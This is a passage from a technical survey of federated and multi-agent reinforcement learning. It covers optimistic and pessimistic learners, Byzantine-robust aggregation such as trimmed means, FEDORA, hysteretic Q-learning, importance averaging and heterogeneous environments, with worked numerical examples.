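$$Q(c) \ge \hat Q(c) - \Gamma(c) \ge \hat Q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge Q(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The optimistic learner loses at most twice its uncertainty about the action it picked. If it can try that action, each trial reduces this uncertainty, so it can't keep losing much for long. The conservative learner loses at most twice its uncertainty about the best action, even if it never tries any action.

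For example, suppose a learner has tried one action 400 times and estimates its value at 8, with a margin of 0.5. It has tried another action once and estimates its value at 7, with a margin of 10, but the true value is 2. The optimist adds each margin to its estimate, compares 8.5 with 17, and takes the second action. If it can run trials, then after 25 of them the estimate is close to 2 and the margin is about 2, so the score falls to around 4 and the optimist returns to the first action. If the data are fixed, the score stays at 17 and the optimist loses about 6 every time it acts. It will also tend to choose such actions, because margins are widest for the actions with the least data.

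*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws the same contrast between optimism, which encourages a learner to go beyond its data, and pessimism, which encourages it to stay within them. A pessimistic learner can match any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. However, Steier (2026) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the data miss states that the target policy visits, no degree of pessimism guarantees an improvement without further assumptions.

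One unreliable agent weakens both guarantees by widening the margin. When the margin is the standard deviation, a bad agent can make it arbitrarily wide. An optimistic group then wastes trials, as FedHQL's server can, and a conservative group avoids the best action if the bad agent's estimate for that action differs from the others'. Both groups need a margin that one agent can't widen at will.

### A robust mean with a bonus or a penalty

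Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, built such a margin and used it in both ways. Each agent sends, for a given state and action, the average of its sampled targets and the number of samples behind it. With $m$ agents and a corrupted share ε, the server then does the following:

1. It finds the $(2εm+1)$-th largest sample count and lowers every larger count to that level.
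2. It draws an interval around each agent's average. A larger count gives a narrower interval.
3. It finds the largest set of agents whose intervals all have a point in common and drops everyone else.
4. It averages the remaining agents, weighting each by its lowered count, and calculates a margin for the result.

Suppose four of five agents estimate the value of the action left as 10, the fifth may be Byzantine, and each estimate has an interval of 1.5 on either side. If the fifth agent reports 0 and claims a million samples, the server lowers the claimed count to the others' level, finds that the fifth interval doesn't touch the rest, and drops it, so the combined estimate is 10. If the fifth agent reports 12, its interval overlaps the others, so the server keeps it and the combined estimate becomes 10.4. The fifth agent can move the estimate by at most 0.6, by reporting 13, where its interval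 just touches theirs. With four times as many samples, the intervals are half as wide and the maximum shift is 0.3.

When all agents have $n$ samples, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \varepsilon\right),$$

leaving out logarithms. The first term in the brackets is the usual benefit of numbers, and the second is the price of the corrupted agents. With 100 agents of which 10 are corrupted, the two are equal, and adding more agents at the same corrupted share helps less and less.

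For agents that can run new trials, the server adds the margin to its estimate, as FedHQL does with the deviation. The guarantee holds for a corrupted share of up to $\frac13(1-\frac1m)$, which allows one bad agent in five. All honest agents follow the same policy, and they contact the server only when one of them has doubled its count for some state, action and step. In a million episodes, each agent sends at most 19 requests for each such combination. The honest agents' total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. As long as ε is no more than $1/\sqrt m$, the total shortfall grows with the numbers of agents and episodes at the best rate possible without corruption.

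When the data are fixed, the server subtracts the margin instead. The corrupted share must be under a third. If fewer than $2εm+1$ agents have data on a state and action, the server sets the value to 0. With five agents, one of which may be bad, at least three must have data. The lone discoverer's reward therefore has no effect, and the group chooses right.

Uneven data also weaken the guarantee. If one agent has 1,000 samples of an action and the other 99 have one each, the server lowers the 1,000 to 1, and the extra data don't improve the guarantee at all. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss of this kind. Even an honest agent with unlimited data can't make the estimate precise, since a liar could claim to have as much. When agents can run trials, the server can avoid most of this loss by sending all honest agents to the same places, which evens out their data. It could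 also send them to check the discoverer's claim.

More recent work, including trials, has strengthened the case for optimism. *Federated UCBVI* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a similar optimistic method for honest agents whose environments differ slightly. The method's regret, the total reward lost by not acting optimally, falls with the square root of the number of agents, apart from a small additional term for the differences between their environments.

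*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) studies the slot-machine problem with agents that communicate without a server. It reports that a small amount of corruption can make ordinary cooperative methods lose at a constant rate forever. Its proposed robust method keeps nearly all of each agent's gain from cooperation, even with Byzantine agents present. Corruption still causes some losses, which an earlier proof shows must in general grow in proportion to the total corruption.

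### Fixed data of uneven quality

Chen and colleagues' guarantees cover small problems in which the server can list every state. Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked with neural networks and agents that were honest but had learned from poor examples. They gave each of ten agents 5,000 recorded steps of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Five agents had records of an expert policy, and five had records of one that performed about a third as well. Neither the agents nor the server knew which agents had the expert records.

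Each agent learned a policy and a critic, a network that estimates action values. Agents that learned alone did badly and their results varied a lot, since 5,000 steps provide little data. Averaging the policies gave worse results than learning alone, whether or not the critics were averaged too. Pooling the raw data on one machine didn't fix the problem either. Averaging has the same weakness here as in the left/right example, except that the error now comes from half of the group.

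Their method, FEDORA, makes four changes:

- Agents with better policies count for more. Each agent uses its own critic to estimate the value $J$ of its own policy on its own data, and its weight is proportional to the size of its data times $e^{0.1J}$. A lead of 20 in $J$ multiplies the weight by about 7.
- When an agent updates its critic, it computes the target with the higher of two values, its own critic's and the shared critic's. A cautious critic marks down actions that are rare in its own data, though another agent's data may cover them well.
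- The policy pays a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, and another for straying from the shared policy.
- An agent relies less on its own records whenever the shared policy looks at least as good as its own.

The maximum is thus used in a setting without trials, where the earlier calculation makes it look reckless. The penalties make it workable by keeping the policy close to recorded actions, so an inflated value for an untried action is less likely to change behaviour.

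In the main test, 50 agents, half of them with expert data, learned three simulated walking and hopping tasks, with 20 agents taking part in each round. FEDORA beat every other federated method and matched or beat training on all the data pooled together. The average weight of the weaker agents fell to 0, so the server ended up ignoring them, while that of the expert agents rose to 0.1. On the hopping task, FEDORA still worked well when only a fifth of the agents had expert data. Removing the weights hurt performance most, followed by removing the optimistic targets. Rengarajan and colleagues also tested FEDORA on a wheeled robot, using data from four policies, one of which drove into obstacles. Only FEDORA's policy reached the target without a collision.

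The choice of weights mattered. The expert data averaged a reward of 3.6 per step and the weaker data 3.11, so weighting agents by the average reward in their data gave them almost equal weights and hardly helped.

But each agent estimates $J$ with its own critic, so an agent whose critic overestimates everything by 50 gets about 148 times the weight it should have, and its inflated critic then dominates the shared one. Rengarajan and colleagues tested agents with poor data, including data from random behaviour, but none that misjudged or misreported its own score. FEDORA's weights suit a group of honest agents, but a hostile agent could exploit them by overstating its score.

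Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2025) later found in *FOVA* that existing methods, including FEDORA, lost about 40% of their performance when the quality of the data differed between agents. The averaged policy was also consistently worse than the agents' own policies were on average. In their method, each agent compares the actions that its own policy, the shared policy and its recorded data suggest in a state, and learns from the one with the highest value. Here too, a conservative penalty offsets the optimism of taking the maximum, by lowering the values of actions outside the data.

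Across 16 sets of walking and running data, FOVA averaged 3,853, compared with 3,214 for the best earlier method and 2,233 for FEDORA. Its advantage reached 56% when agents had data of mixed quality. FOVA's server still weights all agents equally. Each agent is protected because it can reject the shared policy's proposal in its own learning, though an agent with a bad critic will also reject good proposals.

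### Optimism about teammates

Researchers also use "optimism" in a different sense when several agents act in the same environment and share a reward. A bad result may then be a teammate's fault, so an optimistic learner assumes that its own action was not to blame.

The Climb Game, which Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use as their example, shows why this can help. Two players each choose A, B or C and both receive the same reward:

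| First player's choice | Second player plays A | Second player plays B | Second player plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to play A. But while the second player is still choosing at random, the first player's average reward is −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C, so an ordinary learner gives C the highest value. Once both play C, the first player can improve by switching to B. The second then does the same, and the pair stays at a reward of 7.

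Hysteretic Q-learning changes one detail of the update. With δ for the gap between the target and the old estimate,

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\delta \ \text{ if } \delta > 0, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \beta\delta \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where β is smaller than α. Good news moves the estimate quickly and bad news slowly. If β is a tenth of α and the second player still chooses at random, the first player's estimates settle around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C. It now prefers A, and if the second player learns to do the same, both get 11.

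The same asymmetry misleads the learner when low rewards are due to chance. Palmer and colleagues use a version in which two players who both choose B receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. A hysteretic learner with the same rates would value this gamble at about 12.7, more than the sure 11 from A, so a pair that had settled on B would stay there. Palmer and colleagues also tested a larger game of this type, in which two firefighters choose equipment. Learners with β at half of α found good joint choices when rewards were fixed, but drifted towards the gamble when some rewards were random. Their own method discards episodes whose total reward is lower than coordinated play would produce, and it mostly led both agents to the best choice.

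The gains on less contrived tasks can be small. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had two agents tilt a table together to keep a ball in the middle. They compared plain Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning and their own method, which gives extra weight to the better outcomes of an agent's action when averaging over what its teammate might do. The returns over ten runs were:

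| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking method, best of three settings | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Plain decentralised Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The best method beats plain Q-learning by about 1%, which could be chance with ten runs each. The difference in spread is more convincing, since the optimistic agents rarely had a bad run. Zhang and colleagues' sample-based updates assume that the same joint action always leads to the same next state, so they don't address misleading random outcomes either.

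With neural networks, optimistic Q-learning can also amplify the overestimation to which deep Q-learning is already prone, as Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*. They moved the optimism into the policy update, where an agent learns only from evidence that an action was better than average. Their method beat strong competitors on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. They left random rewards to future work.

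Hysteretic learning also assumes that the teammate will improve. Suppose the second player in the Climb Game is faulty and always chooses between A and B at random. The first player's average reward is then −9.5 for A and 0 for C. An ordinary learner discovers this and plays C. The hysteretic learner gives the −30s little weight, so it values A at about 7.3 and keeps playing it. FedHQL's bonus shrinks once the agents agree, and a margin like that of Chen and colleagues shrinks as data accumulate. But the hysteretic learner never stops discounting bad outcomes, so a permanently unreliable teammate can exploit it or waste its effort for as long as they work together.

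## Honest agents with little experience or a different environment

The faulty teammate in the Climb Game never improves, but many misleading agents are learners that have too little experience so far or have learned correct values for conditions the others don't face. Averaging their estimates with those of a better-informed agent can leave that agent worse off.

### Three hunters with unequal practice

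Robotics researchers encountered this problem early. In 1993, Tan proposed strategy sharing, in which Q-learning agents periodically all replace their tables with the average. *Expertness Measuring in Cooperative Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi, Asadpur and colleagues, 2000) tested this method on three simulated hunters, each chasing prey in its own arena. A hunter received a reward of 5 or 10 for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. For every six hunts by the first hunter, the second had three and the third had one. They shared their tables after every 50 hunts.

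Besides taking a plain average, the hunters also tried weights based on each hunter's record. A hunter gave its own table 30% of the weight and split the other 70% among hunters with higher scores, with more going to those further ahead. The results table shows how much faster or slower the hunters caught their prey than when they learned alone.

| How the hunters weighted each other | Prey that moved at random | Prey that fled |
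|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.7% | −7.6% |
| Rewards minus penalties | −15.3% | −51.2% |
| Rewards plus penalties | +7.6% | +13.9% |
| Rewards only | +9.9% | +14.2% |
| Penalties only | +8.3% | +14.4% |

Plain averaging was worse than not sharing. Unequal practice explains only part of the loss, because hunters with equal practice also did 3.1% worse on fleeing prey when they averaged. The harm also depended on the task. When three pairs of robots learned to push an object to a target, plain averaging cut the number of moves by 1% to 4%, and weighting by rewards plus penalties cut it by 14% to 25%.

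Scoring agents by their rewards minus their penalties did by far the most damage. Suppose a hunt takes 500 moves, with a penalty of 0.1 per move and a reward of 10 for a capture, so each hunt nets about −40. At the first exchange, the hunters have completed 30, 15 and 5 hunts and have net scores of −1,200, −600 and −200, so the novice ranks highest. The most practised hunter then replaces 70% of its table, and 44% of its new table comes from the novice.

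Counting penalties as a sign of expertise avoids this, since a hunter that often fails learns which moves to avoid. But *Expertness Based Cooperative Q-Learning* (Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour, 2002) reports a flaw in this score, found in further tests with the hunters. Once the practised hunter had learned the task, it collected fewer penalties than the novice, so the novice came to rank higher. The practised hunter then started learning from the novice, and the whole group got worse.

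They also filled the second hunter's table with random numbers between 0 and 1. Plain averaging was among the methods harmed most, as was weighting by rewards plus penalties, one of the better scores in the first experiment. Most entries in the hunters' tables were negative, so random positive numbers probably made poor moves look attractive. When they instead added a little random noise to every number the hunters exchanged, plain averaging was one of the least affected methods, because the errors partly cancelled. All the scores measure a hunter's experience, and none measures whether its table is right. Nili Ahmadabadi and Asadpour left detecting agents with wrong tables to future work.

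### Why equal averaging waits for the least experienced agent

Rewards and penalties are a rough guide to experience. Coverage, the number of times an agent has tried each action in each state, measures it more directly and lets the weights differ from entry to entry. Woo and colleagues worked out what these weights should be.

Suppose two agents are learning the value of an action that is truly worth 10. Both start with an estimate of 0, and for simplicity every target is exactly 10. With a learning rate α of 0.05, each visit closes 5% of the remaining gap between the estimate and the target. An agent that has visited the action 100 times has an estimate of 9.94, and an agent that has visited it once has an estimate of 0.5. If both adopt the plain average, each ends up with 5.22. The second agent gains a lot, but the first loses almost half of what it had learned and has to relearn it before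 the next exchange.

The slowdown is worse in larger groups. If only one agent in 20 ever tries the action, the other 19 keep sending back the old average. Even if that agent learned the exact value between exchanges, the group's error would shrink by only 5% per round.

After $n$ visits, a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of an agent's starting error remains. Woo and colleagues therefore weight each agent's estimate by the inverse of that share. For a given state and action, agent $k$ with $n_k$ visits since the last exchange gets the weight

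$$w_k = \frac{(1-\alpha)^{-n_k}}{\sum_j (1-\alpha)^{-n_j}}.$$

In the example, importance averaging gives the two agents 99.4% and 0.6% of the weight, and the average is 9.88. Each agent has to send its visit counts along with its values, which doubles the size of the messages.

### What the guarantees promise

Woo and colleagues proved guarantees for both rules when agents learn from their own wanderings. For each state and action, take the average of the agents' visit frequencies. The smallest of these averages is $\mu_{\text{avg}}$. The heterogeneity factor $C$ is the largest ratio, over all agents and entries, between one agent's visit frequency and the group's average for the same entry. It is 1 when all agents behave alike, and it can rise to N when only one of N agents visits some entry. To bring the largest error below e, each agent needs on the order of

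$$\frac{C}{N\mu_{\text{avg}}(1-\gamma)^5 e^2}\ \text{ samples with equal averaging, and }\ \frac{1}{N\mu_{\text{avg}}(1-\gamma)^5 e^2}\ \text{ with importance averaging.}$$

These hold for small e and leave out logarithms and a start-up cost.

Both results require only that the agents together visit every entry. The earlier analysis divided by the fifth power of μ_min, the lowest visit frequency of any single agent, so it gave no guarantee if even one agent never visited some entry. The "blessing of heterogeneity" in the paper's title is that agents exploring different places can cover entries that others miss.

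How much the weights matter depends on $C$. In the experiments, the task had two states and 20 actions, and each of the 20 agents always took the same action, different from every other agent's. An agent visited only 2 of the 40 entries, each about half the time. That makes $\mu_{\text{avg}}$ about 1/40 and $C$ about 20, so $C$ cancels the benefit of having 20 agents. Equal averaging then needs at least as many samples per agent as a lone learner that visits all 40 entries evenly, and importance averaging needs a twentieth of that.

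The experimental results were in the predicted direction. Over 100 simulations, with an exchange every 50 steps, both rules reached the correct values, but equal averaging took much longer. Going from 20 agents to 100 also helped importance averaging more than equal averaging. Importance averaging's advantage was smaller than one might expect from the two-agent example, because agents that have never visited an entry still get some weight. With about 25 visits between exchanges and α = 0.05, the one agent that has visited an entry gets 16% of the weight. Ignoring bootstrapping, the entry's starting error then shrinks by about 12% a round, compared with about 5% under equal averaging.

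The two rules did about equally well when agents exchanged values after every step. As the gap between exchanges grew, equal averaging got steadily worse, while importance averaging improved up to 50 steps and then declined at 75 and 100. Woo and colleagues attributed the decline to noisier averages. The noise comes from how the formula weights agents. At α = 0.05, an agent with 200 visits gets 169 times the weight of an agent with 100, though both have almost finished learning and an even average of the two would be less noisy.

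The theorems don't cover these experiments. With 20 agents, γ = 0.9 and 50 steps between exchanges, they require a learning rate of at most 0.000125, but the importance-averaging run used 0.05. At 0.000125, an agent with 50 visits gets only 0.6% more weight than an agent with none, so importance averaging is nearly the same as equal averaging. The factor $C$ in the bound for equal averaging may therefore come more from the proof than from the method, and the simulations are better evidence than the theorems that the weights help.

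### Visits measure practice, not accuracy

In Woo and colleagues' method, the server uses visit counts that the agents report and cannot check them. An agent that claims 1,000 visits where the others report 100 gets practically all the weight. The robust rule of Chen, Zhang and colleagues limits this by lowering the largest claimed counts, but this also ignores some real experience.

Visit counts can also mislead when agents report them honestly. Suppose four agents have visited an action 100 times and correctly value it at 10, and a fifth has visited it 120 times and values it at 0. The fifth agent gets 41% of the weight, so importance averaging gives 5.9, while a plain average gives 8. A badly configured agent can easily be in this position because it acts as often as the others but learns less from each visit. Agent 5 in FedHQL could be an example. The formula also assumes that all agents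 use the same learning rate. In tabular learning, an agent with Agent 5's rate of 0.001 would still have 90% of its starting error after 100 visits, but it would be weighted as if it were fully trained.

Importance averaging suits identical learners that differ only in which parts of the environment they have visited. Woo and colleagues prove their results for agents of this kind, all learning in the same environment.

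### Correct values for somewhere else

In Jin and colleagues' setting, taking an action in a given state earns every agent the same reward but can lead them to different states, as when drones fly in different winds. If the agents average their tables after every update, as QAvg allows, the average changes exactly as if one agent were learning in an imaginary environment whose transition probabilities are the average of the real ones. Jin and colleagues prove that QAvg converges to the optimal values of this imaginary environment, even when each agent makes several updates between exchanges.

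No agent lives there. For example, two agents can each push a door that leads to a room with a reward of 10, or take a side path for a reward of 6. The first agent's door always opens. The second agent's door is locked, so pushing it leaves the agent where it was. With γ = 0.9, the first agent learns on its own that the door is worth 9, and the second learns to take the side path. In the averaged environment every push opens the door half the time, so a failed push costs only a delay. The door's value $V$ satisfies

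$$V = 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5\,V),$$

which gives 8.2. That beats the side path, so for as long as the second agent follows the shared table it pushes a locked door and earns nothing. Neither agent has made a mistake, and more data would not help.

The shared table isn't a good compromise either. If both agents always push, they earn 4.5 on average, less than the 6 they would get from the side path. Jin and colleagues state a lemma implying that the imaginary environment never overrates a policy, but the door is a counterexample, because always pushing is worth 8.2 in the imaginary environment and its true average is 4.5. A second lemma, which does not rely on the first, limits the difference between a policy's imaginary value and its true average, in either direction, to $\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, where κ measures how far the agents' transition probabilities lie from their average. QAvg's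 policy therefore falls short of the best shared policy by at most twice that amount. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 10, so this guarantee is informative only if κ is below about 0.06.

The losses in Jin and colleagues' experiments were much milder. They gave each agent a copy of one environment blended with random noise. On randomly generated tasks, the final score of QAvg's policy fell 6%, from 35.4 with no noise to 33.3 when noise made up 80% of each copy. On a task of walking along a windy cliff, it fell by less than 0.3%. They measured these scores in the original environment, though, so the scores don't measure how each agent fared in its own.

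One remedy is to share all of the network except a short private vector that describes each agent's environment. Each agent feeds its vector into the network along with the state and leaves it out of the averaging. On balancing and walking tasks with different pole and leg lengths, agents with private vectors did better on average in their own environments than agents that shared everything. In a new environment, an agent could adapt by relearning only the vector.

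### Differences make rare exchanges expensive

Agents that all face the same environment can exchange values infrequently with little harm. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) proves that this changes when environments differ. Having many agents still reduces the errors from random sampling. But if agents make $E$ updates between exchanges and $T$ updates in all, then for a wide range of learning rates the error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $E/T$. Exchanging every tenth update therefore eventually requires about ten times as many samples to reach the same error as exchanging after every update.

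The error arises because each agent's value estimates drift towards its own environment's values between exchanges. Averaging after every update keeps the agents on a common path, but averaging tables that have drifted apart does not give the same result as an update in the averaged environment. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the error fell quickly at first, then rose again and levelled off, so a group that stopped at the low point would do better than one that kept training. They suggest using a different learning rate in each phase, which requires estimating when the error will start to rise.

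A similar bias affects SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that federated SARSA settles at the solution of an equation that depends on each agent's environment separately, not at the solution for the averaged environment. The bias grows with the number of updates between exchanges.

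### One critic for many environments

The locked door does harm because the two environments call for different actions. Sharing values can also slow learning when the best action is the same everywhere. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a common training setup, where one policy, called the actor, collects experience in many versions of a task at once, and a single critic learns to estimate the value of each state from all of it. This setup has no separate agents or servers, but the critic's estimate is the same blend that a server would get by averaging honest critics from the different versions.

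After each trial, the update makes the actor more likely to repeat the chosen action if the result was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the result and the estimate is called the advantage. When versions of the environment differ in difficulty, a shared critic's estimate is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hard ones.

Liu and colleagues' smallest example has two versions, each drawn half the time, and two actions. In the easy version the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0.9. In the hard version they earn 0.2 and 0. As the actor settles on the right action, the shared critic's estimate approaches 0.6, while separate critics would approach 1 and 0.2. The advantages are then about:

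| Trial | Reward | Advantage with separate critics | Advantage with a shared critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version, right action | 1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Easy version, wrong action | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Hard version, right action | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Hard version, wrong action | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The shared critic gives a mistake in the easy version a positive advantage and the right choice in the hard version a negative one. Averaged over the two versions, the right action has an advantage of 0 and the wrong one −0.15 in both columns. This is why the standard theory treats the choice of critic as harmless. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

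A learner's actual updates vary randomly around the average, and each one changes which actions it tries next. Liu and colleagues prove that, for bandits with fixed rewards and one action that is best in every version, the actor ends up choosing that action with either critic. With exact separate critics, every update after some point raises the best action's probability. With an exact shared critic, some updates keep lowering it indefinitely if the best action's reward differs between versions. In the example, about half of all late updates lower it. These updates shrink as the probability approaches 1, so the harm is slower and less steady learning. The proofs don't establish how much slower learning is, or that the shared critic is behind at every point.

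### Testing separate value estimates

The experiments changed only the critic. The conditioned critic received a label for the environment, such as a level number, but the actor did not. One design gave the critic a separate output for each environment on top of shared layers. The other, called FiLM, scaled and shifted the shared features for each environment.

The clearest test used pole-balancing with two levels, one with gravity 10 and the other with gravity 50. Over 20 runs, the shared critic's value estimate for the starting state settled between the two levels' true values, and its average advantage on the hard level stayed negative. Critics with a separate output for each level fitted the hard level badly at first but then caught up. The actor trained with them reached a return of about 200, while returns with the shared critic stayed lower and varied more. When both levels had the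 same gravity, the two kinds of critic did equally well. Sending all the data through one of the two outputs also gave no gain, so the extra output alone did not cause the improvement.

The gains were larger on harder tasks. A simulated two-legged walker trained on 100 terrains, 90 of them difficult, and was then tested on 100 new ones. Its average return was 90.7 with a shared critic, 155.6 with FiLM and 190.4 with separate outputs. Making the shared critic five times larger did not close the gap. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, each actor trained on 200 levels of a game and then played 600 unseen ones. FiLM raised the average score by 21.2% and separate outputs by 40.8%, though separate outputs scored below the shared critic on two games, Heist and Plunder.

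On the walking task, giving each terrain a completely separate value network made learning much slower than either conditioned design, because each network learned from only a hundredth of the terrains. Sharing most of the critic and separating its final estimates worked best.

Labels given to the critic account only for differences in value, so they would not help the agent at the locked door, which needs a different policy. Jin and colleagues' private vectors give the policy that kind of information, which helped in their tests. But when Liu and colleagues gave the terrain's label to the actor as well as the critic, returns collapsed on both the training terrains and new ones.

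## Corrupted value estimates in a large federation

Honest agents that lack experience, or that learned in a different environment, do limited harm because their estimates still come from real learning. A Byzantine agent can send any number, so averaging does not protect even a large group from a few bad messages. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, Maity and Mitra simulated 2,000 agents that shared their estimates through a server, and two corrupted agents were enough to ruin the shared table of estimates.

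### How a small average bias grows

Suppose that in every round the server's average is too high by the same amount $c$ for every state and action. The table then settles where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big] + c.$$

Try a table that exceeds the true one by a constant $k$ everywhere. The maximum on the right is then also too high by $k$, so the right side exceeds $Q^*$ by $\gamma k + c$. The two sides agree when $k = \gamma k + c$, which gives

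$$k = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each round discounts the existing bias by $\gamma$ and adds a new bias of $c$, so the total $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots$ approaches $c/(1-\gamma)$.

Maity and Mitra's agents learned a grid world with 100 states, 50 actions, rewards no larger than 10 and γ = 0.7. In the mildest case, 2 of the 2,000 agents each added 10,000 to the values they sent. This raises the mean by 2 × 10,000 / 2,000 = 10, so the learned values settle 10/0.3 ≈ 33 too high. No true value in this task can exceed 10/0.3, so 0.1% of the agents can cause an error as large as the largest possible true value. At γ = 0.99, the same bias would shift the values by 1,000.

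A uniform shift like this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the errors must differ between actions to change behaviour. For example, suppose an agent can leave a room, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, or wait in the room for no reward. With γ = 0.7, leaving is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7. If one agent in 2,000 adds 10,000 to its value for waiting in every round, the mean for waiting is 5 too high. After one exact round, the value of waiting in the table is 0.7 × 10 + 5 = 12. Waiting now has the higher value, so each later round computes its value from its own previous value, and it rises towards 5/0.3 ≈ 16.7. Every agent that follows the table waits forever and receives no reward.

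Maity and Mitra measure the largest error anywhere in the table. This measure doesn't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones, so agents may still act well when the error is large. Their choices are guaranteed to be good if the error is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best.

The server can again limit messages to possible values, which lie between −33.3 and 33.3 if rewards lie between −10 and 10. Two corrupted agents among 2,000 can then move the mean by at most 0.067 and the learned values by at most 0.22. If a tenth of the agents are corrupted, these bounds rise to 6.7 and 22, so the server needs a better rule when the corrupted share is larger.

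Averages with unequal weights have the same weakness. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proved, for machine learning spread over many computers, that no linear combination of the workers' messages withstands even one Byzantine worker. An agent whose message has weight $w$ can subtract the weighted sum of the other messages from the number it wants and send the difference divided by $w$. This also works against importance averaging, where an agent can inflate its own weight too. The 2017 paper's own rule, Krum, picks the message closest to most of the others. It tolerates $f$ Byzantine workers in a group of more than $2f+2$, so five workers can include one bad one. But a server that uses a single message loses the noise reduction that made sharing worthwhile, unless it repeats the selection to include more workers.

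### The trimmed mean

A trimmed mean keeps most of the benefit of averaging and limits what any one message can do. The classical version throws away the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Maity and Mitra use a variant from Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, which pulls extreme values in instead. For each state and action, the server does the following:

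1. It splits the messages at random into two equal halves.
2. It sorts the first half and notes two thresholds, one a share ζ of the way up from the bottom and one the same share down from the top.
3. In the second half, it raises every message below the lower threshold to that threshold and lowers every message above the upper threshold to that one.
4. It averages the second half.

Suppose 20 agents estimate the value of an action worth 10, and two of them send 1,000,000. Each half of the messages, sorted, is 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1,000,000. With ζ = 0.2, the thresholds are the second and eighth values of the first half, 9 and 11. Clipping the second half to this range gives 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 and 11, which average 10.1. The plain mean of all 20 messages is about 100,000.

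Since the server sets ζ well above the corrupted share, corrupted messages cannot fill either end of the sorted list. Both thresholds therefore lie within the range of the honest messages, and so does the result. The table never leaves the range of possible values, however large the numbers corrupted agents send.

Corrupted agents can still do harm by sending values that are wrong but not extreme. If honest messages follow a bell curve, few lie more than $\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations from the centre. Corrupted agents gain nothing by going much further, so if they make up a share ε of all agents, they can move the average by roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations. With 1% corrupted, this is about 0.03 standard deviations.

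The harm is greater when honest messages include rare, extreme values. Suppose an honest message is 0 in 99% of cases, and 10 or −10 in 0.5% each, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Corrupting 1% of the messages is enough to replace every 10 with a 0, which lowers the average to −0.05. The altered messages look exactly like honest data from a source that never produces a 10, so no rule can distinguish the two cases. In general, when such values are possible, a corrupted share ε makes an error of order √ε unavoidable. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that the trimmed mean has an error of this order for any data with finite variance, and of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for data without extreme values.

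### Robust Async-Fed-Q

Maity and Mitra's method, Robust Async-Fed-Q, divides each agent's $T$ steps of experience into $K$ rounds of $H$ steps. The agents only collect evidence during a round, and the table changes once, at the end.

1. The server sends its current table to all agents, and the table stays frozen for the whole round.
2. Each honest agent acts in its own copy of the environment for $H$ steps. Whenever it tries an action, it calculates the usual target, the reward plus γ times the highest value that the frozen table gives for the next state.
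3. For each state and action, the agent averages its targets from all its visits in that round. If it made no visits, it sets the average to 0.
4. The agent sends these averages to the server.
5. The server applies the trimmed mean to each entry separately.
6. It moves the table part of the way towards the results and starts the next round.

In ordinary federated Q-learning, agents update their own tables many times between exchanges, so their estimates drift apart even when all the agents are honest. With a frozen table, all honest agents estimate the same number, and their estimates differ only by chance.

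Averaging within each agent reduces the differences between honest messages before the server sees them, which makes bad messages easier to spot. Suppose that one target typically varies by 5 around its mean. If each agent sent a single target, honest messages would often be off by 10, so a corrupted agent could also send a number 10 too high without standing out. With a tenth of the agents corrupted, this could shift the average by about 1, and adding more agents at the same corrupted share wouldn't help. If each agent first averages 400 targets, honest messages vary by only 0.25. A corrupted agent can then be off by only about 0.5 without standing out, which shifts the average by 0.05. If it goes further, the server pulls its message back to the threshold. The server never has to identify the corrupted agents, because closer agreement among honest agents limits how far a false message can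 shift the average.

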